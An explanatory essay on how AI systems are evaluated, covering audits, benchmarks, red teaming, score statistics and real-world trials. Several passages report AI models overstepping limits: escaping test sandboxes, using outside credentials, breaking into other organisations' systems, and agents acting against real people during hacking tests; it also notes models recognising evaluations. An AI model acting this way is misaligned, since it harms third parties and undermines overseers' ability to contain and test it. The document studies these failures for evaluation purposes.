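Littlewood and Strigini also point out that the formula treats the next project as similar to the earlier ones, though nobody has measured how similar they are. This is a serious problem for new AI models, because the supplier may keep the same staff and checklist while changing the training data, the training method, the size of the model and the tools it can use. In 2026, Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models got onto the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta and OpenAI disclosed similar incidents, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence'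 Safety Accord*. A model that can only write replies cannot do this, so ten successful releases of such models would have provided very little evidence about the first one that could act.

Bad findings are more informative than good ones. If the reviewer discovers that nobody reran the tests after the last change to the system, every published score describes an earlier version. Confirming that the tests were rerun establishes only that the scores are worth reading.

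### What only the records can show

A review of the development process can establish facts about a test that can't be learned from the system and its score alone, such as whether the developer released the version it tested. To check this, a reviewer can compute a short digital fingerprint of the tested files, which changes if anyone alters a single character, and compare it with the fingerprint of the files now in use. For the shop's assistant, the comparison has to include the prompt, the filters, the policy documents and the tools. The shop can fingerprint its own files but not a model on the supplier's servers, so someone with access to those servers has to fingerprint the model.

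A review's findings also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues point out that changes to a model, the software around it or users' behaviour can make an accurate audit conclusion misleading within days or weeks. They propose that every finding state the assumptions it depends on and lapse automatically when one of them stops being true.

A review can also look for test questions that leaked into the training data, which would inflate the score. An outsider may suspect a leak from odd results, but a reviewer with access can search the training data for the questions and close rewordings, and check who could open the test files before training ended. The search can miss translations and loose paraphrases, so finding no match does not rule out a leak.

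Developers can also leave out the runs that went badly. Suppose the shop's assistant makes a mistaken refund in one conversation in 1,000. The chance that it gets through 2,000 test conversations without a mistaken refund is 0.999²⁰⁰⁰, or about 14%. If the testers repeat the exercise ten times with fresh messages, the chance of at least one clean run is 1 − 0.865¹⁰, or about 77%. They can then publish only a clean run, and readers cannot detect the omission from the report because it contains no false statements. A reviewer can check for missing runs by comparing the published ones with the computing bills, or with a log in which testers had to enter each run before starting it. Brundage and colleagues observe that public information about frontier AI, meaning general-purpose systems within about a year of the best, rarely shows whether a company's negative findings were "softened or withheld".

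A process review depends on complete records, which the developer usually keeps. In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Researchers from two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, went to OpenAI to investigate. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, they planned to stay two days but spent six, over three visits, and OpenAI supplied a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after the researchers had pointed out gaps. Less persistent reviewers might have based their conclusions on the partial set.

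A complete set of records may be too large for people to read. The investigators had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents, and they acknowledged in their report that these agents have much worse judgement than human researchers (Mother Jones, *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all*, 2026). One of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that the agents' output often lacked important details or was wrong, overconfident or very hard to understand.

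### An early test of a third-party method

*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, a 2026 conference paper from Carnegie Mellon University, describes a complete method for outside reviewers. The assessor first identifies the people in six roles, from the leaders who approved the system to the members of the public it affects. A chart shows how much responsibility each role has for each stage of the work. The assessor then interviews these people about every stage, from the original business case to monitoring after release, and collects data, code, models and documents.

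She then grades each part of each stage twice, once for how people did the work and once for the result, on a four-step scale from "lagging" to "industry-leading". She derives an overall rating from these grades, using language borrowed from financial auditing. One possible rating is that she had inadequate access to perform the evaluation, so a developer cannot pass by withholding its records.

Members of the research team tried the method on two systems. At a private firm, they interviewed four people about a tool that labelled business documents. At a public agency, they interviewed seven people about a system for allocating housing assistance. They revised the questions between the two sets of interviews. They also gave six specialists in assurance, auditing or governance a ten-minute presentation of the method and asked for their opinions.

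The interviews revealed problems that a test of the software would have missed. The firm had started the labelling project largely to show it was doing something with AI, although there was little evidence that the task was feasible. Nobody had adequately consulted the employees who were meant to use the tool, and one of its designers described the result as "building something that no one was asking for". In the housing project, a user wanted to know how the model would affect people downstream but had no way to find out. Three successive teams had worked on that system, and one interviewee struggled to answer questions about work done long before. The researchers concluded that outside review may be most valuable at the start, when problems are easy to fix and the people who made the decisions are still there.

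The study supports the method's interviews much better than the rest of the method. The researchers did not collect the systems' data, performance records or documentation, so the trials show little about how well the method judges results. The firm had already stopped using the labelling tool before the review, and nobody tested whether following the recommendations improves a system. The researchers call their evidence exploratory, but most such tools have less. An earlier survey they cite found that about two-thirds of tools for responsible AI came without even suggestive evidence of being usable or effective.

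Most of the specialists found the method comprehensive and expected it to be easy to learn. But one thought it less suitable for general-purpose AI, and another could not imagine any organisation they had worked with agreeing to outside assurance. Both doubts are relevant to the companies that build the most capable models.

### Outside review of frontier developers in 2026

The most detailed plan for these companies is *Frontier AI Auditing*, led by the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI). Brundage and colleagues argue that auditors should examine the whole company, because harm can come from weak security or from a model the company uses only internally. They define four assurance levels by how much auditors must take on trust.

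The lowest level, AAL-1, matches current best practice, and they recommend it as a baseline for all frontier AI. They recommend that the leading companies move soon to AAL-2, at which auditors see more private information and rely less on what the company tells them. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. Neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is feasible yet, so for now even a thorough audit depends on some honesty from the company being audited.

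Outside review gained political support on 29 September 2026, when President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's AI company signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Under the accord, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have internal controls, an internal team to check that the controls work, an independent external auditor or evaluator to assess them, and an independent committee of the board to receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

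Eastland reports in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* that the accord carries no legal weight and that the administration had been sceptical of outside reviewers. Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks, who attended the meeting, had called outside assessments "pseudoscience". NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) points out that the accord also sets no penalties and does not specify who will choose the auditors or what standards they will apply.

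The evaluators had already published their own terms in the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, an open letter of 18 September 2026. The signatories ask companies to take in several evaluation organisations and give them full editorial control over their reports. They also ask that these organisations have no other significant business with the companies they assess and accept no payment that depends on their findings.

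OpenAI's arrangements show how far practice has moved towards this. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors who would work with privileged access to the company's models and systems. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, describe the tasks and terms. One assessor, the nonprofit Transluce, published its own account, *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

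| Assessor | What it will examine | Reported terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice | Four months; OpenAI selects the staff whom assessors may interview and can withhold information on technical, security or commercial grounds |
| Goodfire | Models during training, to find and correct unwanted behaviour | "Deep access", without further detail; OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience |
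| METR | Alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | A narrower scope than METR had proposed in October |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, unpaid; OpenAI approves the staff and can request redactions; no publication of results on internal-only models |

According to OpenAI, assessors receive model checkpoints (saved versions of a model), source code, and training and evaluation data, depending on what each assessment needs. A reviewer would need these materials to look for leaked questions or dropped runs. But Transluce will see only a selection of the internal tests, so it cannot know what the rest would have shown. It can ask for more, and has promised to publish what it requested, what OpenAI declined and how that affected its conclusions, so that readers can see what the review could not cover.

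Transluce also says its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged employee-level access in September. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors and the planned work but concludes that the agreements do not meet that pledge.

Too little time is another common complaint. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, had agreed with OpenAI on five business days to test the Astra model before release but got four. SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment. Under AEF-1, a disclosure standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days.

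Who controls the report also matters. People familiar with the talks told Reuters that in early October both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what embedded evaluators could publish. The companies reasonably worry that evaluators will carry trade secrets to rivals, but readers may need the same information to judge the risk. Anthropic replied that evaluators it has worked with before control their own conclusions and publications, but that it reserves the right to approve reports from new ones. OpenAI replied that it redacts confidential information but does not seek approval of whole reports, and that evaluators can disclose major redactions.

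Reviewers can also come under pressure without a contract. METR and Redwood stood by their findings on the Hugging Face break-in and said that OpenAI's feedback and redactions had removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also acknowledged that, while drafting and editing, they had weighed the risk of discouraging developers from inviting outsiders to investigate the next serious incident.

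Conflicts of interest are hard to avoid in such a small field. Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, although Accenture also has a business arrangement to promote Anthropic's AI tools to companies. If that business counts as significant, the choice fails the evaluators' own conditions. METR takes no payment from AI companies, but it has disclosed that it has a reason to stay on good terms with them because it works with their unreleased models and uses their products for free. It has also disclosed that some of its staff have close personal relationships with the companies' employees. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have met during their careers.

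Brundage and colleagues propose remedies used in finance: mandatory disclosure of financial ties, standard contracts so that companies cannot shop for a lenient auditor, waiting periods for people who move between auditing and industry, and a body to oversee auditors. Most of these would take years to set up. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the accord's signatories have agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for their internal controls in place a month later.

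## What can laboratory evaluation establish?

Once the shop knows which version of the assistant it is running, it can send messages to a copy and count the mistakes. The count depends on both the system and how the testers set it up, and often nobody has checked whether the test resembles real customer conversations closely enough.

### Four forms of laboratory evaluation

A fixed benchmark uses the same questions and scoring rule for every system. The shop could write 400 customer messages, agree on the correct response to each, and send the messages to its current assistant and a possible replacement. Since the messages are identical, a difference in scores must come from the systems, how the testers set them up, or chance. The shop can also rerun the benchmark after every change to the system prompt to check whether the change broke anything.

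In red teaming, attackers, who may be people or programs, vary everything except the system itself. They can read each reply before deciding what to try next, so they find failures that nobody had listed beforehand. The shop first has to decide what counts as a success (say, a refund on an order that doesn't exist), what the attackers may know, and how long they have. A single success disproves the claim that no customer can get such a refund, and the shop can replay the conversation later to check whether its fix worked.

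The share of attacks that succeed doesn't measure how often the assistant fails with ordinary customers, who aren't trying to break it. A red team that finds no failures may have stopped too early. If an attack works once in 100 attempts, a team that tries it ten times has a 90% chance of missing it, while 500 tries reduce that chance to less than 1%. A report of no successful attacks means little unless it gives the number of attempts and the attackers' skill and access.

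A simulated environment lets testers control the conditions around the system. The shop's dummy payment service can start every test with the same orders and delay its confirmation on demand, so testers can produce a rare event a thousand times in an afternoon without paying anyone twice. Anthropic used this approach to test whether its models break out of a sandbox, a computing environment meant to confine them. It deliberately weakened the sandbox and ran more than 1,800 scenarios, most of which a model could solve only by escaping. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of the scenarios. No company could responsibly create that many opportunities to escape on live systems. Because the scenarios were designed to elicit this behavior,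 the rate in ordinary work may be very different.

A simulation is safe only while the system being tested cannot act outside it. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) gave AI agents internet access during a test of their hacking skills, so that they would have the tools a real attacker has. In a small number of runs, the agents used that access to act against real people, which was not part of their task. UK AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests and resumed most of its evaluations only after it had restricted internet access, begun monitoring runs as they happened and reconsidered the design of the tests.

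Controlled studies with recruited users can support claims about what a system does for people. The shop might recruit 200 people, give them all the same complaint to settle, and randomly assign half to use the assistant and half to use the old help pages. With random assignment, the groups differ only by chance in patience, age or skill with computers. If the people with the assistant do better by more than chance would explain, the assistant is the cause. But the recruits differ from real customers because the shop pays them to take part and they aren't trying to get their own money back.

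### Why a failed test is hard to interpret

Elicitation is the effort testers make to bring out what a model can do, and a low score may only reflect weak elicitation. Testers may write a poor prompt, stop a run too soon, or withhold a tool the model needs.

A clear recent example is ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games from the nonprofit ARC Prize. The games come without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. Scores depend on how many actions the player needs compared with human testers. In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. The result puzzled OpenAI because the same model had solved open problems in mathematics and finished a Pokémon game.

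OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traces much of a model's low score to the test setup, or harness. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again before each move. When the history grew too long, the harness also deleted the oldest part. OpenAI kept the reasoning and had the model summarise old history, as it does in its own products. The score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much output. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

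ARC Prize then tested OpenAI's next model, GPT-6 Astra, on games it does not publish. It used both its standard harness and one adapted to OpenAI's memory features, and varied the model's reasoning setting. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores.

| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
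| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The same model on the same games scored from 17.5% to 99.9%. On the standard setup, it did better with no reasoning than with a little. A tester who had run only the low-effort version would have wrongly concluded that the model was poor at learning new games.

The pattern continued in November. ARC Prize's *Results* lists a 17 November score of 100% for GPT-6.2 Astra on the adapted setup. The model scored 70.3% on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize figures that Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

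Both figures are correct, but they support different claims. The 100% score shows that the model can learn these games with its memory features. The 70.3% score shows how the model performs with a minimal interface, where it has to decide for itself what to write down. It doesn't show that the model is unable to learn the remaining games, since it learned them in the other run. ARC Prize wants the 70.3% score because the minimal interface lets it test every company's models in the same way. The Decoder reports that ARC Prize defended its official scores on these grounds when OpenAI published its own. A company choosing a model would learn more from the adapted setup if its own product uses the same memory features.

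Extra help can also change what a test measures. In another setup, ARC Prize let Astra write and run code, and Astra built a route-finding program for a maze game. ARC Prize notes that its human testers had no such tools, so this result reflects the model and its tools together.

Successes need some checking too. A player could complete a game by trying every possible move, yet learn little about it. ARC Prize therefore tested about 500 members of the public and compared the number of actions they took with the number AI systems took. With the adapted setup at maximum effort, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions on 96% of levels than the median person who completed the level, which is hard to explain by brute force.

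Weak elicitation matters most when a developer wants to claim that a model cannot do something dangerous. The tester has to try the best available prompts and tools, because an attacker will. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models after testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. This was a sensible response to inconclusive results. Testing with the best possible setup would be misleading if the claim were about everyday performance.

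### How precise is a score?

Suppose a system would answer a share p of all questions of some type correctly, and testers draw n of those questions at random. Each answer counts as 1 or 0 and has variance p(1 − p). The average of n independent answers has variance p(1 − p)/n, and its square root is the standard error of the score:

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

A score of 80% on 400 questions has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2/400) = 0.02, or 2 percentage points. A score falls within two standard errors of the true rate about 95% of the time, so the true rate is probably between 76% and 84%. If the replacement assistant scores 82% on a similar set of questions, the shop has little reason to switch. The shop would need 1,600 questions to halve the standard error.

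The same formula applies to Anthropic's sandbox results. Mythos 5.2 reached outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios and Opus 5.5 in 3.3%. With 1,800 scenarios, each figure has a standard error of about 0.4 points, so the test does not show which model does this less often. The older Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios, a gap too large for chance to explain.

Many published comparisons rest on much smaller samples. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional work. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* notes that Astra's score covered 122 tasks and Fable's only 113, because the leaderboard excluded nine tasks from Fable's score in which another model had stepped in. With 122 tasks, the standard error of one score can be as large as 4.5 points, so the two totals alone can't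 show whether the lead is more than chance. The lead might hold up in a task-by-task comparison, which removes the luck of drawing easy or hard tasks.

The formula also assumes that answers are independent, and they seldom are. Suppose the shop's 400 messages consist of 40 groups of ten, each about one part of the returns policy. An assistant that has misunderstood the rule on gift cards will probably get most of those ten messages wrong. For groups of m questions in which answers have a correlation of ρ, the variance is larger than the simple formula gives by a factor of

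1 + (m − 1)ρ

If ρ is 0.5, this factor is 5.5, and the standard error rises from 2 points to 4.7. If the answers in a group always match, the shop has in effect asked 40 questions, and the standard error is 6.3 points. ARC-AGI-3 has this structure, because each game has several levels and a player who understands a game will tend to do well on all of them. Adding levels to existing games therefore improves a score's precision less than adding new games does.

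Studies with people are usually even less precise, because recruiting another participant costs more than adding another test question. If about half of each group in the shop's study of 200 recruits settles the complaint, the difference between the groups has a standard error of 7 percentage points. The study could detect a large benefit from the assistant but would probably miss a small one.

A standard error covers only the uncertainty from sampling a particular set of questions or people. It does not include the effect of the choice of harness, which changed GPT-6 Astra's score at maximum effort by 36 points, and it does not show whether the testers asked the right questions.

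### Does the test measure the right property?

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the property it is said to measure. Even the scoring rule affects it. OpenAI reports that on AA-AnalystAgent, a test of work with spreadsheets and reports, GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts. A system with a 90% chance of answering each question correctly on each attempt would score about 59% under this rule, but almost 100% if one correct answer in five attempts were enough. The lenient rule is suitable for supporting a claim about capability, but the strict rule is better for evaluating an assistant that people have to rely on.

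When a system tests well but performs poorly in use, the reason is often that the test measured the wrong thing. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (Mondal and Bhardwaj, 2026) collects 28 cases from education, healthcare, software and law in which good test results did not lead to usefulness in practice. Programs that write code can score highly on tests that check only for correct output, yet nearly 40% of the solutions in one study had security flaws. A widely used hospital tool for predicting sepsis did well in its maker's validation, then missed 67% of cases in use while raising alarms about 18% of patients.

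Mondal and Bhardwaj also warn that averages hide failures. If one message in 20 comes from a customer who paid partly by gift card, an assistant can fail all of those customers and still score 95%. Because they looked for examples of the gap, their collection shows that it occurs in several fields but not how common it is.

Some of these problems can be fixed in the laboratory. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed a study of medical advice to find out which differences between test and use had mattered. Language models identified 95% of conditions correctly when doctors had written a complete description in one message. The figure fell to 83% with messages in patients' own words, and to 64% with conversations of several turns. A benchmark made of realistic conversations could have revealed this 31-point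 decline, but not the further drop to 34% that occurred when people used the models and made the decisions themselves. The size of each drop depends partly on the order in which the differences are analysed, and Raman and colleagues caution that the figures may not carry over to other settings.

One proposal is for every benchmark to come with a card that lists who wrote the questions, whether each question contains all the information needed, whether the test has more than one turn, and who makes the final decision. Users then note next to each entry whether it holds in their own setting. For a shop that tests an AI system on scripted customer messages, the card might list that every message includes an order number. Real customers often forget theirs, so the shop can fix the messages before anyone runs the test.

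Every laboratory evaluation also relies on the system behaving in the test as it would elsewhere. Models often recognise tests. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Its good behaviour there is therefore weaker evidence of how it will behave in use. How much weaker depends on whether the suspicion changes what the model does, and a LessWrong post by cheema (2026), *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, argues that Anthropic has published little about this.

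### Leaked questions and saturated tests

Suppose a model would get 60% of a test's questions right without having seen them, but 20% of the questions have leaked into its training data and it remembers the answers to those. Its score will be 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 68%. If the same share of a longer test has leaked, the standard error shrinks but the 8-point overestimate remains, so readers become more confident in a score that is too high.

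The usual defence is to keep questions secret. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a technical report on the competition's earlier benchmarks, says the organisers report top scores only on private and "semi-private" tasks to limit leaks and over-tuning. Leaks are hard to diagnose from outside. With the official harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on ARC-AGI-3's public games and 7.8% on the unpublished ones. Familiarity with the public games could explain the gap, but so could the public games being easier, and the two scores alone are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

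Tests made from old problems warrant the same suspicion, because the model may remember the answers. In one of Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 published software vulnerabilities. To interpret that figure, a reader needs to know how many of the descriptions appeared before the model's training data ended. Newly found bugs avoid this problem because no answer has been published. A Mozilla engineer told Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 had roughly doubled its predecessor's results when searching for bugs in the Firefox browser. This is less precise evidence of skill, but it is harder to attribute to memory.

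Secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to notice bad questions. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, therefore recommend that benchmark makers publish their procedures but protect the questions in current use. Their paper also gives a simple model of how a benchmark wears out. How well a question distinguishes between leading systems is

d = φ(θ − c)(1 − z)

Here θ is the difficulty of the question, c is the capability of the leading systems, and z is a number from 0 to 1 for how far the question has leaked or developers have trained towards it. The function φ is highest when θ equals c, because a question that every system gets right, or every system gets wrong, does not help to tell them apart. The model is theoretical, and Esposito and Zhang do not measure how far any benchmark has leaked.

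ARC-AGI-1, the oldest of the three ARC Prize benchmarks, has also become saturated, meaning that it no longer distinguishes the best systems from one another. Ten entries dated between June and November 2026 all score 98.5% on it, but the same systems range from 89.2% to 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2.

On ARC-AGI-3, the best OpenAI score rose from 7.8% on 9 July to 99.95% on 2 September. This increase overstates the progress made in those eight weeks, because the setup changed as well as the model. On the standard setup, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large increase.

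A saturated benchmark is still good evidence that a system can do the tasks in it, but it provides no evidence about harder tasks. ARC Prize stresses that its games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world. A system with a perfect score may also still fail sometimes. The standard error formula gives zero at a score of 100%, but a finite test always leaves some uncertainty, so a run without failures needs different statistics.

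New test questions cost more as systems improve, because fewer people can write problems that are hard for the best systems. Esposito and Zhang argue that companies will spend too little on this work, since most of the benefit of a good benchmark goes to others.

### Diagnosing simulated patients

In October 2026, *Science* published a Microsoft study that uses laboratory evaluation well. Its system, MAI-DxO, coordinates several AI agents that act as a panel of doctors. It starts with a patient's first complaint rather than a complete file, asks questions and orders tests, then names a diagnosis. According to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing*, the system was right on 83.2% of 304 very difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36.1% for generalist physicians; on 325 cases from emergency departments,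 the figures were 80.3% and 46.8%.

With hundreds of cases, gaps this wide cannot be due to chance. The format also avoids a common objection to medical benchmarks, that they give the system all the relevant facts in advance. The study is strong evidence that AI can work through written cases step by step and diagnose them more accurately than the physicians it was compared with.

The 83% score is weaker evidence for Microsoft's panel of agents. According to UA.News' *Microsoft system diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation*, which relays a TechCrunch report, OpenAI's GPT-5 with a short prompt got 78.9% of the difficult cases right on its own. The panel added about four percentage points and cut the estimated cost of tests by about $3,000 a case. On the emergency cases, it made no significant difference to accuracy or cost. The panel helped a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, much more,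 raising its accuracy from 46.4% to nearly 69%. Researchers could measure these differences because the simulation let them replace one part of the system and run the same patients again.

The comparison with doctors is also limited. The physicians could consult reference materials but worked alone. Hospitals usually pass such hard cases to specialists or teams, and the study included neither. The journal publishes its cases together with the diagnoses, so a model's training data may include some of the answers. This is less of a concern for the emergency cases, which come from a hospital database with restricted access.

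A written case also cannot show how the system would do with a frightened patient who forgets to mention a medicine. The journal chooses cases that end in a notable diagnosis, so they provide little evidence about how often the system would send a healthy person for needless tests. The savings are based on estimates of what the chosen tests would have cost, not on money any hospital has saved.

Microsoft plans to study the system next at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Patients who agree will talk to it while they receive their normal treatment, and researchers will compare its recommendations with the decisions of the patients' doctors.

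## What can real-world trials establish?

Shadow mode is the form of real-world trial that exposes people to the least risk. The hospital study that Microsoft plans in Boston is close to shadow mode because the patients' own doctors will still treat them. Each increase in exposure beyond shadow mode lets testers answer a question they could not answer before, but it also means a mistake can hurt more people.

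### From shadow mode to general use

In shadow mode, an employee answers the customer and the shop only stores the assistant's draft. The shop learns how the assistant would respond to real messages. A bad draft harms nobody, though the shop still has to protect its customers' data. The method suits single decisions, such as whether to approve a refund, but is much less suitable for conversations, because the customer's second message responds to the employee. If the draft asks for a photograph of a damaged parcel and the employee doesn't, the shop never finds out whether the customer would have sent one.

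In a supervised pilot, the assistant answers a small number of customers while staff check its replies. Some regulators run schemes for such pilots. The shop learns how customers react and whether its staff catch the assistant's mistakes, but the first customers bear the risk. A good result supports only supervised use, since nobody has seen what happens when the staff stop checking.

In a staged release, the shop gives the assistant to 1% of customers, then 10%, then everyone, and checks the results before each increase. This tests whether the assistant can handle more people and stranger requests when staff read only a sample of its replies. Suppose the shop has 10,000 conversations a day, and a fault appears in one in 5,000. A week at 1% covers 700 conversations, with a 13% chance that the fault occurs at least once. A week at 10% raises the chance to 75%. Customers in the early stages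 bear the risk, usually without knowing that they are among the first to use the assistant.

A staged release can't show what caused a change. If complaints fall in the week the shop gives the assistant to more customers, the reason might be the assistant or the end of the Christmas rush. In a randomised trial, the shop randomly assigns customers to the assistant or the old service over the same weeks, so it can estimate what difference the assistant makes. Customers with the assistant bear the risk of its mistakes, while the rest miss out on any benefit during the trial.

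After general release, monitoring can show whether the assistant still works when the returns policy changes and can detect events too rare to show up in any trial, but everyone who uses the system bears the risk. METR (2026), reporting on a survey of AI users, describes evidence from broad use as plentiful and fairly cheap but typically distorted by selection effects. For example, the shop reads complaints, but a customer who gives up after a wrong refusal never sends one. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* gives a similar example from hiring: an employer sees how well its hires perform but not how the applicants it rejected would have performed.

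Raman and colleagues propose that testers first collect real conversations and use them to find and fix anything unrealistic in the benchmark. Testers would then run studies with people only for questions that transcripts can't answer, such as whether patients follow the advice they get.

### What randomisation secures

Every complaint has two possible outcomes, one with the assistant and one without it, and the shop only ever sees one of them. Let Y₁ be 1 if the customer would settle the complaint with the assistant and 0 if not, and let Y₀ be the same for the old service. If customers choose for themselves, the gap in settlement rates between users and non-users equals

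(average of Y₁ − Y₀ among users) + (average of Y₀ among users − average of Y₀ among non-users)

The first bracket is the effect of the assistant on the people who used it. The second is the difference between users and non-users that would have existed without the assistant. If confident customers prefer the assistant and would settle 80% of their complaints with or without it, compared with 60% for everyone else, an assistant that has no effect appears to raise the settlement rate by 20 percentage points. Random assignment makes the second bracket zero on average, which leaves the effect of the assistant and sampling error.

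This result applies to one trial. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) contains 33 guidelines and a template for stating a result, which specifies the people, the task, the kind of AI access, the estimated change in a human outcome, the alternative and the period. Any broader claim needs more evidence. The shop can't use a December trial with English-speaking customers, in which the alternative is the help pages, to predict how the supplier's next model will do or to determine whether the assistant works for customers who write in Polish or beats a well-staffed phone line. The guidelines are new, and nobody has yet tested whether following them improves a study.

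An average effect also doesn't show whether a given answer was right. Suppose that, in every 100 complaints, the assistant settles 12 that the help pages would not have settled and fails to settle seven that they would have. The trial will show a gain of five percentage points, but researchers can't identify the seven customers because nobody saw what would have happened if they had used the help pages instead.

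People may also ignore the system they are assigned. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (Lobentanzer, 2026) reviews a trial at the University of California, Los Angeles, with 238 physicians and two tools that listen to a consultation and draft the notes. One tool cut the time physicians spent on notes by 9.5%, and the other by 1.7%, which could easily be chance. The physicians used the tools in only about a third of visits, and roughly 15% never used theirs. The trial therefore measured the effect of offering a tool, which is what a hospital needs to know before buying one. If the offer changed nothing in the other visits, the effect of using a tool may be about three times as large.

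*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency* points out that a system can predict outcomes well even if decisions based on its predictions don't improve those outcomes. For example, a shop might correctly identify the customers who are about to leave, send them all a voucher, and lose them anyway.

### Trials in medicine

A controlled study with human users falls between laboratory evaluation and a real-world trial. The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) describes one such study, by Andrew Bean and colleagues, which Raman and colleagues later reanalysed. Nearly 1,300 people online received scenarios written by doctors, such as a young man with a severe headache after a night out. They had to name the likely condition and choose what to do next. The researchers randomly assigned some participants to use a language model and the others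 to search the web or use their own judgement.

On their own, the models chose the right next step in 56% of cases. People using the models did so in 44%, no better than people without them. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* reports that the models included GPT-4o. Participants often didn't know what information to give, small changes in wording produced very different answers, and many people could not tell good advice from bad. This is sound evidence that access to these models did not help these participants with ten made-up cases. None of the participants had the illness they were describing. A person with a real headache knows more about it and has a better reason to keep asking, but may also be too frightened to think clearly.

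Some studies cited alongside this one had no users. Raman and colleagues list an audit by Tiller and colleagues among their evidence that models do worse in deployment than in tests. According to CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time*, Tiller's team asked five public chatbots about subjects such as cancer and nutrition and judged half the answers inaccurate and incomplete. This was a laboratory evaluation, so it can't show what patients would have done with the answers.

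*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) describes a study that came closer to practice without letting the AI affect anyone's treatment. In 660 visits at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, health workers examined real patients and wrote a care plan, then revised it after reading comments from a language model. A physician independently examined and treated each patient, and later compared the worker's two plans without being told which was which. The study measured changes in the plans, but it could not measure effects on health because it did not assign patients to different care.

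The workers changed their prescriptions in 54% of cases. Whether these changes were improvements depends on who judged them.

| Judge | Verdict on the AI's comments |
|---|---|
| The health workers | Helped them give better care in 95% of visits; contained an error in 0.5% |
| Academic physicians, who read the notes on 59 selected patients | Cut the share of plans with an error by 16 percentage points |
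| On-site physicians, who had examined the patients | A cut of 4 points for the same 59 patients and 1 point for 450 patients, both within the range of chance |
| Laboratory tests | Fewer negative tests for malaria, more for urinary infections and anaemia, and no clear increase in cases found |

Much of the disagreement between the two groups of physicians seems to come from patients with high blood pressure. Abaluck and colleagues suggest that the academics may know more about long-term risks, or that the physicians who met the patients may have had a better idea of which treatments would work for them. The study can't settle which explanation is right, but it does show that an organization that asks only its own staff whether the assistant helps should expect a flattering answer.

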